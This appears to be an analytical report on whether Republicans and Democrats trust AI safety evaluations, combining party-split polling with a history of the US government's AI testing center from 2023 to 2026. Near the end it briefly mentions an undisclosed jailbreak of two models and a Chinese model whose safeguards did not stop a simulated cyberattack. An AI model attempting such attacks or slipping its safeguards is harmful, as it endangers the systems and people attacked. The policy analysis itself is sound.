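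However, vaccine advice affects what people do with their own bodies and their children's, and schools and employers have enforced it, which gave politicians a grievance to take up. Most people don't have to do anything in response to an AI evaluation. They may have little reason to form an opinion about who ran it unless a bad result leads to the removal of a product they use, or a good result clears one they fear.

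## What Republicans and Democrats think of AI testing

Most Americans have never had to decide whether to believe an AI evaluation, but pollsters have asked them whether they worry about AI, whether they support mandatory testing, and whether they trust whoever would be in charge. In 2026 most Republicans and most Democrats were worried about AI and wanted it tested. But the party that had trusted the government more to handle AI in 2024 trusted it less than the other party did by 2026.

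### Worry about AI

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025. Among Republicans, the share fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in June 2025. Most of the rise among Democrats came while Joe Biden was president, so it can't be a reaction to Donald Trump's return. The drop among Republicans might be, since it came at some point between 2023 and 2025.

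The parties were just as close in a survey of 2,519 adults that October, reported in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). About 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society.

By June 2026, Democrats may have started to become more worried about AI than Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 61 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth. But this 9-point gap could be due to chance. The poll had only about 350 people from each party, so the margin of error on the gap is roughly 10 points, judging by the margin the pollster gives for the whole sample.

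How much people worry about AI is a poor guide to whose safety tests they would believe. Two equally worried people could disagree about a government test, with one accepting the result as conclusive and the other thinking the government would rig it.

### Support for testing

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) asked 1,330 adult citizens in February and March whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. Seventy-seven percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans said too little. The center emphasizes that majorities in both parties gave this answer, but the parties differed by 24 points. The question was about regulation in general, so respondents may have been thinking of rules on jobs or fake videos rather than safety tests. With Trump in office, Democrats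 could also use the question to criticize his record.

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 72 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans supported a bill to make companies test their most powerful AI systems before release. The institute is an advocacy group that campaigns for AI regulation, so its wording deserves a close look. Its pollsters told respondents that Congress was considering the bill and that the required testing included "tests to ensure these systems cannot be weaponized by bad actors". According to the question, supporters say the bill would prevent large-scale harm and stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology, while opponents say it would slow innovation and "give the government too much control over AI development".

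The question is reasonably fair because it gives an argument for each side. But it came 31st of 35, after respondents had read several times about bioweapons, nuclear attacks and loss of control, which probably raised support. Under this bill, the companies would do the testing. The question doesn't mention anyone checking their work, so the 72 percent figure doesn't show whether either party would believe the results.

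The poll's other questions show where the parties begin to differ. The table gives the percentage in each party who chose the option described.

| Option | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts testing models for national security risks | 56 | 65 | −9 |
| A formal safety review before release | 64 | 66 | −2 |
| A law requiring companies to test before release | 72 | 72 | 0 |
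| Government-led safety standards, not company-led ones | 67 | 61 | +6 |
| Required government review, not voluntary review | 70 | 62 | +8 |
| A formal review process, not reliance on companies' own tests | 76 | 64 | +12 |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, not an absence of regulation | 73 | 56 | +17 |

Most of these gaps are within the margin of error, but the same people answered every question, so the pattern is more reliable than any single row. Republicans are at least as supportive as Democrats when the question is a yes or no on testing. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to choose the government over the companies, and compulsion over freedom. The first row also refers to tests that the federal government was already running under a Republican president, which may have raised Republican support.

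In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its account of the poll, the AI Policy Institute calls the differences between the parties "negligible" and says the widest in the study was an 11-point gap on export controls. But its published figures show a 17-point gap on a temporary ban and several others wider than 11 points.

Still, the finding of broad support doesn't depend on an advocacy group. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent would not. If three in ten respondents were Republicans, a slight majority of them would have supported the requirement even if everyone who didn't support it was a Republican.

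### Confidence in the government and in AI companies

People can want AI to be tested and still distrust whoever tests it. The clearest evidence on trust comes from the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), which compares surveys from 2024 and February 2026. Pew asked how much confidence people had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The table shows the percentage who had not too much confidence or none. A positive gap means that Democrats were more distrustful than Republicans, whereas in the earlier tables on elections and vaccines it meant that they were more trusting.

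| Little or no confidence in | President | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government, 2024 | Biden | 54 | 70 | −16 |
| The government, 2026 | Trump | 74 | 61 | +13 |
| Companies, 2024 | Biden | 59 | 60 | −1 |
| Companies, 2026 | Trump | 65 | 53 | +12 |

Distrust of the government on AI rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans, so the gap between the parties moved 29 points and Democrats became the more distrustful. The party gap in confidence in the national vote count moved more, by 40 points in two weeks in November 2024. Trust in the government on AI therefore seems to depend on which party holds power, though perhaps less than trust in elections does.

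After Trump won in 2024, 82 percent of Republicans were confident in the vote count, but a year after he took office, 61 percent still had little or no confidence in the government on AI. Their party's control of the government had reduced their distrust, while among all adults, distrust of the government rose from 62 to 67 percent.

In both years, 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence in companies, but by the second a 12-point gap had opened between the parties. Elections don't change who runs AI companies, but some of their leaders had become closely associated with one party. Republicans, for example, view Elon Musk much more favorably than the general public does.

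### Did the change of president cause the reversal?

Pew took only one reading under each president, and much else changed between them, so party loyalty may not explain the change in confidence. AI became far more capable and more people used it. Federal policy also changed, which gave Democrats who wanted strict rules a reason to lose confidence regardless of party loyalty. Democrats may also have lost confidence in the government on all issues, in which case their answers are weak evidence of their views on AI in particular.

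The question about companies gives a rough check. If whatever moved opinion about companies by 13 points moved opinion about the government equally, the remaining shift of about 16 points is specific to the government. But that estimate may be too low. If Democrats soured on AI companies because they saw them as Trump's allies, some of the 13 points are also a reaction to his victory.

Anderson and Bishop describe a third survey, taken between the other two, of 3,605 adults in late March 2025, about two months after Trump took office. It found that 56 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans distrusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The 18-point gap isn't strictly comparable with the results of Pew's other question because the wording differs, but it suggests that the parties had already switched positions before the new administration had had much time to show what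 it would do about AI. The switch looks more like the reaction to the 2024 vote count than like the fall in Democrats' trust in the CDC, most of which seems to have come after the agency changed its advice.

In the same survey, 54 percent of Democrats but only a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI. Democrats trusted the EU more than they trusted U.S. regulators, so they evidently hadn't given up on regulators in general.

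*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes an automated survey that has asked 11 new people every day since April 2024 how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered. From December 2024, the month after the presidential election, average support was higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, suggests that people's support for a powerful new technology may depend on how much power their party has in Washington.

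The lines crossed in December, between the election and the inauguration, which fits a link with political power, but gradual trends could also have crossed then by coincidence. Jones's statistical model shows that the parties changed at different rates, but it doesn't show a jump in either party in November. Among all respondents, the clearest turning point came around April 2025, when support stopped rising and began to fall. With 11 answers a day, each month's comparison between the parties depends on about 330 people, all volunteers from an online panel. Supporting the development of AI is also different from believing a safety test. Jones presents the link with political power only as a hypothesis for others to study, which seems right.

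Another change of president would be a much better test. If Democrats stayed distrustful under a president of their own party, the dispute would look more like a lasting disagreement about AI or the technology companies.

### What turns a new issue partisan

People's answers depend heavily on whether a question names a politician. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans prioritized safety over innovation in AI, a gap of 7 points. In the same poll, 4 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, a gap of 36 points. The Republican figure is low compared with the 77 percent of the same Republicans who approved of his performance as president. Another 42 percent of Republicans weren't sure about his AI policy.

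Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would. Annenberg cites this gap, the smallest of the eight, as a sign of how little AI has divided the parties, but it was still 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. These answers mostly reflect what people think of Harris and Trump. They show that people can fit AI into their existing loyalties as soon as someone gives them a reason to, but not that a politician's remark would change anyone's view of a test result.

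*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines this process in state legislatures and identifies four possible triggers: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing area of policy the issue becomes attached to. The evidence comes from four case studies of laws passed between 2019 and 2022, and from a survey in which 129 of the 7,355 legislators contacted took part.

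The survey of legislators had results similar to those of the AI Policy Institute's later poll of voters. Support for making companies assess the risks of certain AI products didn't differ significantly by party. But 67 percent of Democratic legislators preferred formal government regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. The exact numbers are unreliable because the response rate was only about 2 percent.

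The case studies are more informative, because they show legislators dividing over tests:

- In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The original version required proof that the software was free of bias, and some legislators objected. Its Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and kept one that let the public inspect how the software worked. The bill then passed unanimously.
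- Illinois passed a law in 2019, with support from both parties, that made employers tell applicants when AI was analyzing their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires. It had no enforcement provisions, but a group of Republicans voted against it.
- In 2021 Colorado required insurers to test their own pricing software for discrimination. Insurance associations opposed the bill, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, no academics testified, and the vote followed party lines.
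- A year later, Colorado restricted facial recognition in schools and policing. Six academics supported the bill, and Republicans split.

Even a weak testing requirement can divide the parties if the test looks for something they already disagree about, such as racial discrimination. The parties have no such history of disagreement over testing whether AI can help people make biological weapons. If one organization ran both kinds of test, a fight over its bias tests might damage trust in its weapons tests too.

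This evidence suggests plausible causes but doesn't prove them. The two Colorado bills differed in their subject, opponents and witnesses, so nobody can tell which difference split the Republicans. All four cases also predate ChatGPT and concern legislators rather than voters.

In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed an experiment for a representative sample of Americans. It randomly varied what a message about AI said and who delivered it, which can separate the effects of the two. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, job automation and the social effects of language models, and the outcome measured was support for regulation. The published summary does not give results. Such an experiment would show how cues affect support for regulation, but people who support regulation may still doubt safety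 tests.

Research on other issues gives mixed guidance on how strong party cues about AI would be. In *The effect of real-news party cues*, Skytte (2025) prepared two versions of each of 70 real news articles about political proposals, one with the parties' positions and one without. Among 12,177 Americans, the cues had "mostly modest effects" on opinions about the proposals. Earlier experiments had often found that people follow their leaders, but these typically used short invented texts that contained little besides the cue. Real articles also explain the policy, which seems to matter, because the two large experiments in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026) showed that information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but making people think harder did not.

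This may be one reason the parties look so similar in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Most of its policy questions explain the proposal, and some also give arguments for and against it. People who hear only that the president has attacked or praised an evaluation would have less information to judge it by.

Modest effects from one article can also add up. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that Republicans have become much more skeptical of climate science since the 1990s because of a backlash against what Democratic leaders were saying. If they are right, Republicans might turn against AI evaluations after Democrats campaign on the results for a decade or two, even if Republican leaders never attack the evaluations. Few people can check either climate science or AI evaluations, but warnings about climate change implied costs for particular industries from early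 on, while most AI evaluations so far have cost nobody very much.

Republicans' views of AI may have shifted recently in response to a party cue. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans with a favorable view of AI rose from 47 to 54 percent between September and early October, while the unfavorable share fell from 48 to 39. In between, Trump met AI executives at the White House and argued that the industry should regulate itself. But Republicans had viewed AI about as favorably in December 2025 as they did in October, so September may have been a low point after a month of alarming news. The change is also barely larger than chance would produce in an ordinary poll.

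### Which party voters trust on AI

Party cues are clearer when one party "owns" an issue, meaning that voters generally expect it to handle that issue better. In the autumn of 2026, polls differed on which party had that advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which Republicans led slightly, within the margin of error. Two weeks later, Democrats led by 13 points in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). They led by 9 in a poll by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

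| Poll | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, no difference or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena | Released September 15 | 40 | 42 | 18 |
| Quinnipiac | Released September 29 | 42 | 29 | 29 |
| Navigator | October 1–5 | 32 | 23 | 44 |

Quinnipiac's voters weren't simply more Democratic, since Democrats had smaller leads in its poll than in the *Times* poll on both the economy (6 points versus 7) and immigration (3 versus 7). Two weeks of news doesn't seem a good explanation either, because Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on interviews from September 16 to 20, also gave Democrats a significant advantage. Navigator asked about "Trump and Republicans", and Trump's name may have put some people off, but that doesn't explain the difference between the *Times* and Quinnipiac polls.

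A likelier reason is that many people have no settled view, so small differences in how pollsters ask the question can change which party leads. In Quinnipiac's poll, 16 percent offered no opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with no more than 6 percent on any of the other six issues. Navigator found that 44 percent trusted neither party on AI or weren't sure, compared with 20 percent on immigration.

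The parties had given voters little guidance on AI. Rothschild describes Democrats as lacking a unified position and Republicans other than Trump as more cautious about AI than he was. Trump favored rapid development and spent part of that September attacking AI "doomers" online. If he began to count the people who test AI models among the doomers, Republicans would hear the kind of cue about testers that they heard for years about election officials. But many candidates in both parties campaigned against the expansion of AI in the midterms, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

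### Competition with China

The race with China is one issue on which party differences over AI have become visible. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents disagreed about whether it would be acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind to reduce that danger. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries.

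In Quinnipiac's September poll, 77 percent wanted AI companies to slow down or stop until their systems were better understood, and 69 percent said it was important to stay ahead of China, so at least 46 percent held both views. As Claims Journal pointed out, Quinnipiac didn't ask respondents to choose between the two.

How much the parties differ depends on what is weighed against staying ahead of China. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between keeping powerful AI from America's enemies while maintaining a strategic advantage, and giving developers the freedom to innovate, 77 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans chose security. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support export controls (72 percent to 61), which would restrict the sharing of AI technology with countries such as China and Russia, and less likely to support shared international safety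 standards (49 percent to 55).

This gives Republicans and Democrats different reasons to like or dislike the same evaluation. A finding that a Chinese model is easy to misuse would fit with Republican support for export controls. Trump's voters seem to mind delays to American models more, so they might look harder for faults in a test that caused one. People would then judge evaluations by their consequences, much as voters judge a count by who won. This is only a prediction, since nobody in these polls was reacting to an actual finding.

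### Who has heard of the testers?

In Annenberg's survey, 78 percent of Americans said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Americans probably know much less about who tests it, though none of the polls cited here asked whether people had heard of the federal testing center, METR or any other evaluator. The closest evidence is Navigator's finding that 65 percent of Americans weren't familiar with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and 83 percent weren't familiar with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Evaluators are probably no better known, since both men are often in the news and evaluators appear mainly in technical documents.

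The AI Policy Institute's pollsters used more than 90 words to explain what the federal testing center was and what it did before asking whether Congress should give it a permanent basis in law. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said yes. Among independents, 29 percent weren't sure. In the question, the pollsters also warned that a future administration could weaken or abolish the center, which gives supporters of either party a reason to protect it. The answers show that people liked the description of the center, but not whether they trusted the center itself, because most had probably just learned that it existed.

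In these polls, pollsters asked people whether they want AI tests and whether they trust the government, but didn't show Republicans and Democrats the same evaluation result and ask whether they believed it. Everything said so far about how the parties would respond to a real evaluation is inferred from answers to related questions.

The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could show people a short news report that a new model had passed a test of whether it helps with biological weapons, and ask how likely the result was to be correct. For half of them, the report would add that the federal testing center answers to the president, and name him. If this addition changed belief in the result by 10 percentage points more among Democrats than among Republicans, the researchers would need about 3,100 people, divided equally between the parties, to have an 80 percent chance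 of detecting the difference. They should also test a version in which the model fails, because people may trust bad news about AI more readily than good news, regardless of who reports it. If they ran the experiment both before and after a change of president, they could see whether the two parties switched places, as they did in Pew's surveys.

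## The US government's AI testing center, 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department's AI testing center has had three names since 2023, and three people led it in 2026, one for four days. Few Americans have heard of the center, so these changes have probably affected few people's opinion of it. But if one of its findings became controversial, people who disliked it would look for reasons to doubt the center, and supporters of either party could already find some.

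### The AI Safety Institute under Biden

The Biden administration announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. Companies voluntarily let the institute test their models. Congress did not create the institute, so an administration can rename it, reorganize it or replace its director without a vote.

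The institute's work was technical, but its publicity emphasized the president. When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the institute's leadership team in 2024, it quoted Secretary Gina Raimondo crediting "President Biden's leadership" and a White House official saying the government was acting at Biden's direction. Administrations of both parties write press releases this way, but these statements gave Republicans who wanted to see the institute as a Biden project a reason to do so from the start.

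Raimondo appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety. He had founded a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. In March 2024, before the appointment was official, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over it. According to its anonymous sources, they feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people give high priority to preventing human extinction, would compromise the institute's objectivity.

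That objection wasn't partisan and could appeal to people in both parties. Republicans who agree with Trump about AI "doomers" could suspect the institute of exaggerating danger, while Democrats who worry more about discrimination by AI systems could suspect it of neglecting harm that is already happening.

In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published reports on their joint tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Neither report caused a political fight. Some people in Washington, including Republicans, had praised the institute's work with industry on voluntary standards, according to a February 2025 news story reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2025).

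### Dropping the word "safety"

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump returned to office. Fortune (2025) noted that NIST had no permanent director either, amid fears of layoffs at both organizations. A former senior Commerce staffer warned Axios (2025) that being "allergic" to the word "safety" would eventually leave the government knowing dangerously little about the most powerful models.

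Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. Robertson, in *The Verge*, described a shift in the center's focus from overall safety to national security risks and to opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Lutnick wanted the center to evaluate and improve American innovation and to secure American dominance of international AI standards. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had for too long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

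Lutnick didn't name a test or claim that any result was wrong. But a Republican who accepted the complaint would have reason to discount what the institute published under Biden and trust what it published afterward. Trump's press secretary treated the jobs figures much the same way in 2017.

Democrats got a different reason to doubt the center, because it now had to promote the AI industry as well as test its products. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The center doesn't regulate anyone, so its conflict of interest is milder, but a bad test result for a leading American model would still be awkward for a center whose mission is to ensure American dominance.

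The narrower mission could also protect the center. Its evaluations are meant to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Tests for these risks are less likely to divide the parties than tests for discrimination.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, then replaced him with Chris Fall. Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Fall, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) in the conservative *Daily Signal*. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction.

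According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House stepped in to remove Burns after four days, partly because it disliked Anthropic. Earlier that year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

For Democrats, the episode suggests that the White House won't tolerate a tester with ties to a company it dislikes. Republicans could conclude instead that someone from a company hostile to the administration nearly took control of the center, and that others like him might still work there. Burns's past jobs also raise a fair question unrelated to party. People who know how to test the most advanced models often learned to do so at the companies that build them, so almost any well-qualified director will have ties that somebody can object to.

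Fall was a more conventional choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and worked at the Office of Naval Research, according to NDTV. He resigned in July after about three months. His acting replacement was NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had been in office for less than three weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

While Fall was in charge, the center gained and then seemed to lose some standing. In early May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Later that month, the department removed the description of the agreements from its website. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

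### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Much of it concerns defending government computers against hackers. The section on testing creates a secret assessment of how good AI models are at hacking and a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government early access to the most capable models.

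The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to design both. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials may share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but Trump made no provision for publishing them.

A company can then choose to do any of the following:

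- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the model is released to partners. If the public release follows a few weeks later, the government will have had the model for well over a month by then. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted to cut that to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm.

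The order doesn't mention the testing center. The three lead agencies only have to consult the secretary of commerce, through NIST's director, and BGR found that the draft lacked even this requirement. The center still leads the government's unclassified evaluations, but the NSA now decides which models' hacking abilities are dangerous enough to matter.

Companies that decline to take part face no penalty under the order, and its section on testing can't be used to require a license or approval before release. However, the government keeps its powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later. On June 12, it directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including foreign employees in the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department at first cited an undisclosed national security concern, which officials later described as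 a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it had to turn both models off for everyone. The department restored access for a few trusted partners on June 26 and lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

The administration justifies the order on national security grounds. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. A published list of which models are best at breaking into which systems would help criminals, and a company that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them.

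It is harder to see why the framework itself had to be secret. The administration had finished it by August 3, when an official confirmed to reporters that it was complete but did not describe its contents (*CBS News' Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Ten weeks later, the public still had not seen it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether companies that joined could still share models with foreign governments.

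Democrats can reasonably object that officials chosen by Trump are applying a secret standard to companies, including one he has quarreled with. Republicans who want light regulation can also object to what Conner calls a "de facto" licensing system, and would probably complain more loudly if a Democratic president took it over. Published results reassured members of both parties in the MIT audit experiment, but officials can't publish the results of a classified test.

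### What the center published before and after the pause

About a week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the *Journal*'s story, whose unnamed sources linked the pause to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

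Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. Some of his colleagues thought the order assigned a new group work that the center was already doing, so rivalry between offices may also have played a part. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

The center's publication record shows what the pause affected. The table lists its main public evaluations of particular models.

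| Date | President | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) |
| December 2024 | Biden | o1 | OpenAI (US) |
| September 2025 | Trump | DeepSeek models | DeepSeek (China) |
| Late 2025 | Trump | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) |
| May 2026 | Trump | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) |
| July 17, 2026 | Trump | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) |
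| July 23, 2026 | Trump | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) |

Two of these came out after the reported pause, so if the pause covered Chinese models at all, it lasted less than six weeks for them. The larger change came earlier, when the main reports shifted from American models under Biden to Chinese models under Trump, with American models as the comparison. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, for example, found that the model was the most capable from China at its release but still behind the leading American ones.

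This is partly deliberate. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the center to study Chinese models and publish its evaluations. Chinese companies have also released many of their models for anyone to download, so the center can test those without an agreement. An American company that hands over an unreleased model will probably want the results kept private. But a Democrat could fairly ask whether the center would publish a bad result about an American company on good terms with the president.

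Politicians from both parties used the Kimi K3 report, and neither side disputed it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. Lutnick posted that the report showed Kimi K3 behind America's leading models. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, quoted the finding about safeguards as evidence of danger.

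Lutnick and Khanna were each right about the part of the report they chose, although the testers had run only a few tests and called the results preliminary. It helped that neither party had anything to lose from the report. The only company it made look bad was in Beijing, and it supported both Lutnick's claim that America was ahead and Khanna's that the government should worry more.

The Associated Press's November report that the center had stopped publishing its research (*ABC News' Staff at the US center for AI safety (2026)*) is too sweeping, given the two July reports. In early December, the center was seeking public comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, according to NIST. But the newest evaluation of a particular model on NIST's list was still that of Kimi K3. The center was publishing advice on how to test models but very little about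 its own test results.

### Letters from Congress

The first public objection from Congress to the pause seems to have come from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina. He wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, on June 26, and was the letter's only signatory (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). His office announced the letter four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Associated Press dated Congress's questions about the pause to August, but Budd's letter came earlier.

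Budd supported the administration's work on cybersecurity and praised the NSA's expertise, but he wanted the NSA and the center to work together and the center's research to be published "to the extent possible". He argued mainly that open findings help American researchers and companies compete, and he didn't accuse anyone of hiding bad news. He also pointed out that the center had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. This sort of endorsement from voters' own side has raised trust in elections. It could do the same for the center if Republican voters hear about the center at all, although it would count for more if Budd repeated it under a Democratic president.

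Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to the administration on August 3. Their main complaint was the June order to Anthropic. They accepted that the administration "may have been responding to real security concerns", but called its approach opaque, ad hoc and unpredictable, and warned that customers might switch to Chinese models that they could count on being available. They asked what public standards were behind such restrictions, what role the center played in them, whether outside experts could take part in the testing, and how a company could appeal. They also wanted Congress to put the process into law.

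Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick ten days later about the departed directors, the deleted web page and the blocked reports. In one question he describes both Burns and Fall as "ousted", but elsewhere in the letter he says that Fall resigned, which the Commerce Department confirmed. He also complained that the center no longer reported on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda. Trump's plan had asked for that reporting, so a leading Democrat was criticizing the administration for not carrying out its own policy.

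All seven members of Congress wanted more openness and cited competition with China as a reason. Budd and Khanna both treated the center's past findings as reliable. The Democrats criticized the people in charge more harshly, as one would expect with Trump in office.

### Closer to the White House

The center got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), between mid-August and mid-October. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. NIST changed only "AI" to "SI" in at least the end of the mission statement, so the center's work may not have changed much. But its test reports now carry the president's term in their letterhead. A Democrat is likely to notice that, and a future Democratic president would have an obvious reason to change the name again.

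On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by *The Information* that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made AI decisions.

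The Associated Press gave a slightly different account in November. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report *informally* to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration could alter or tone down the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the center more prominence and money. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

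A formal transfer would at least make clear who was responsible for the results. Under an informal arrangement, outsiders can't easily tell whether the White House saw a report before publication or asked for changes. Nobody has produced evidence that the White House changed a report, but it's hard to disprove the suspicions of Democrats who think it did. The same would be true of Republicans' suspicions if the next president were a Democrat and kept the arrangement.

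### Has anyone attacked the findings?

As of early December 2026, no national leader of either party appears to have called any of the center's test results false or rigged. The administration instead objected to a director's past employer, the word "safety" and the center's freedom to publish, while Democrats objected to how the administration ran the center. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the CDC have both faced harsher attacks.

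That restraint is only weak evidence that the center's findings are safe from party politics, because politicians have had little in them to attack so far. The Biden-era tests didn't stop the release of either model. The later reports mostly found that Chinese models were behind or insecure, which suits both parties.

The restrictions on Anthropic in June came closest to testing whether trust in evaluations would divide by party. After a security finding, two popular American models became unavailable to everyone. Democrats had strong political reasons to call the finding a pretext, but the five senators didn't. However, the administration had published neither the evidence nor the standard, and the senators didn't identify in their letter who made the finding, so they had little to dispute except the process. Secrecy can prevent a fight over whether a result is true, but it leaves people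 to judge the result by what they think of the administration.

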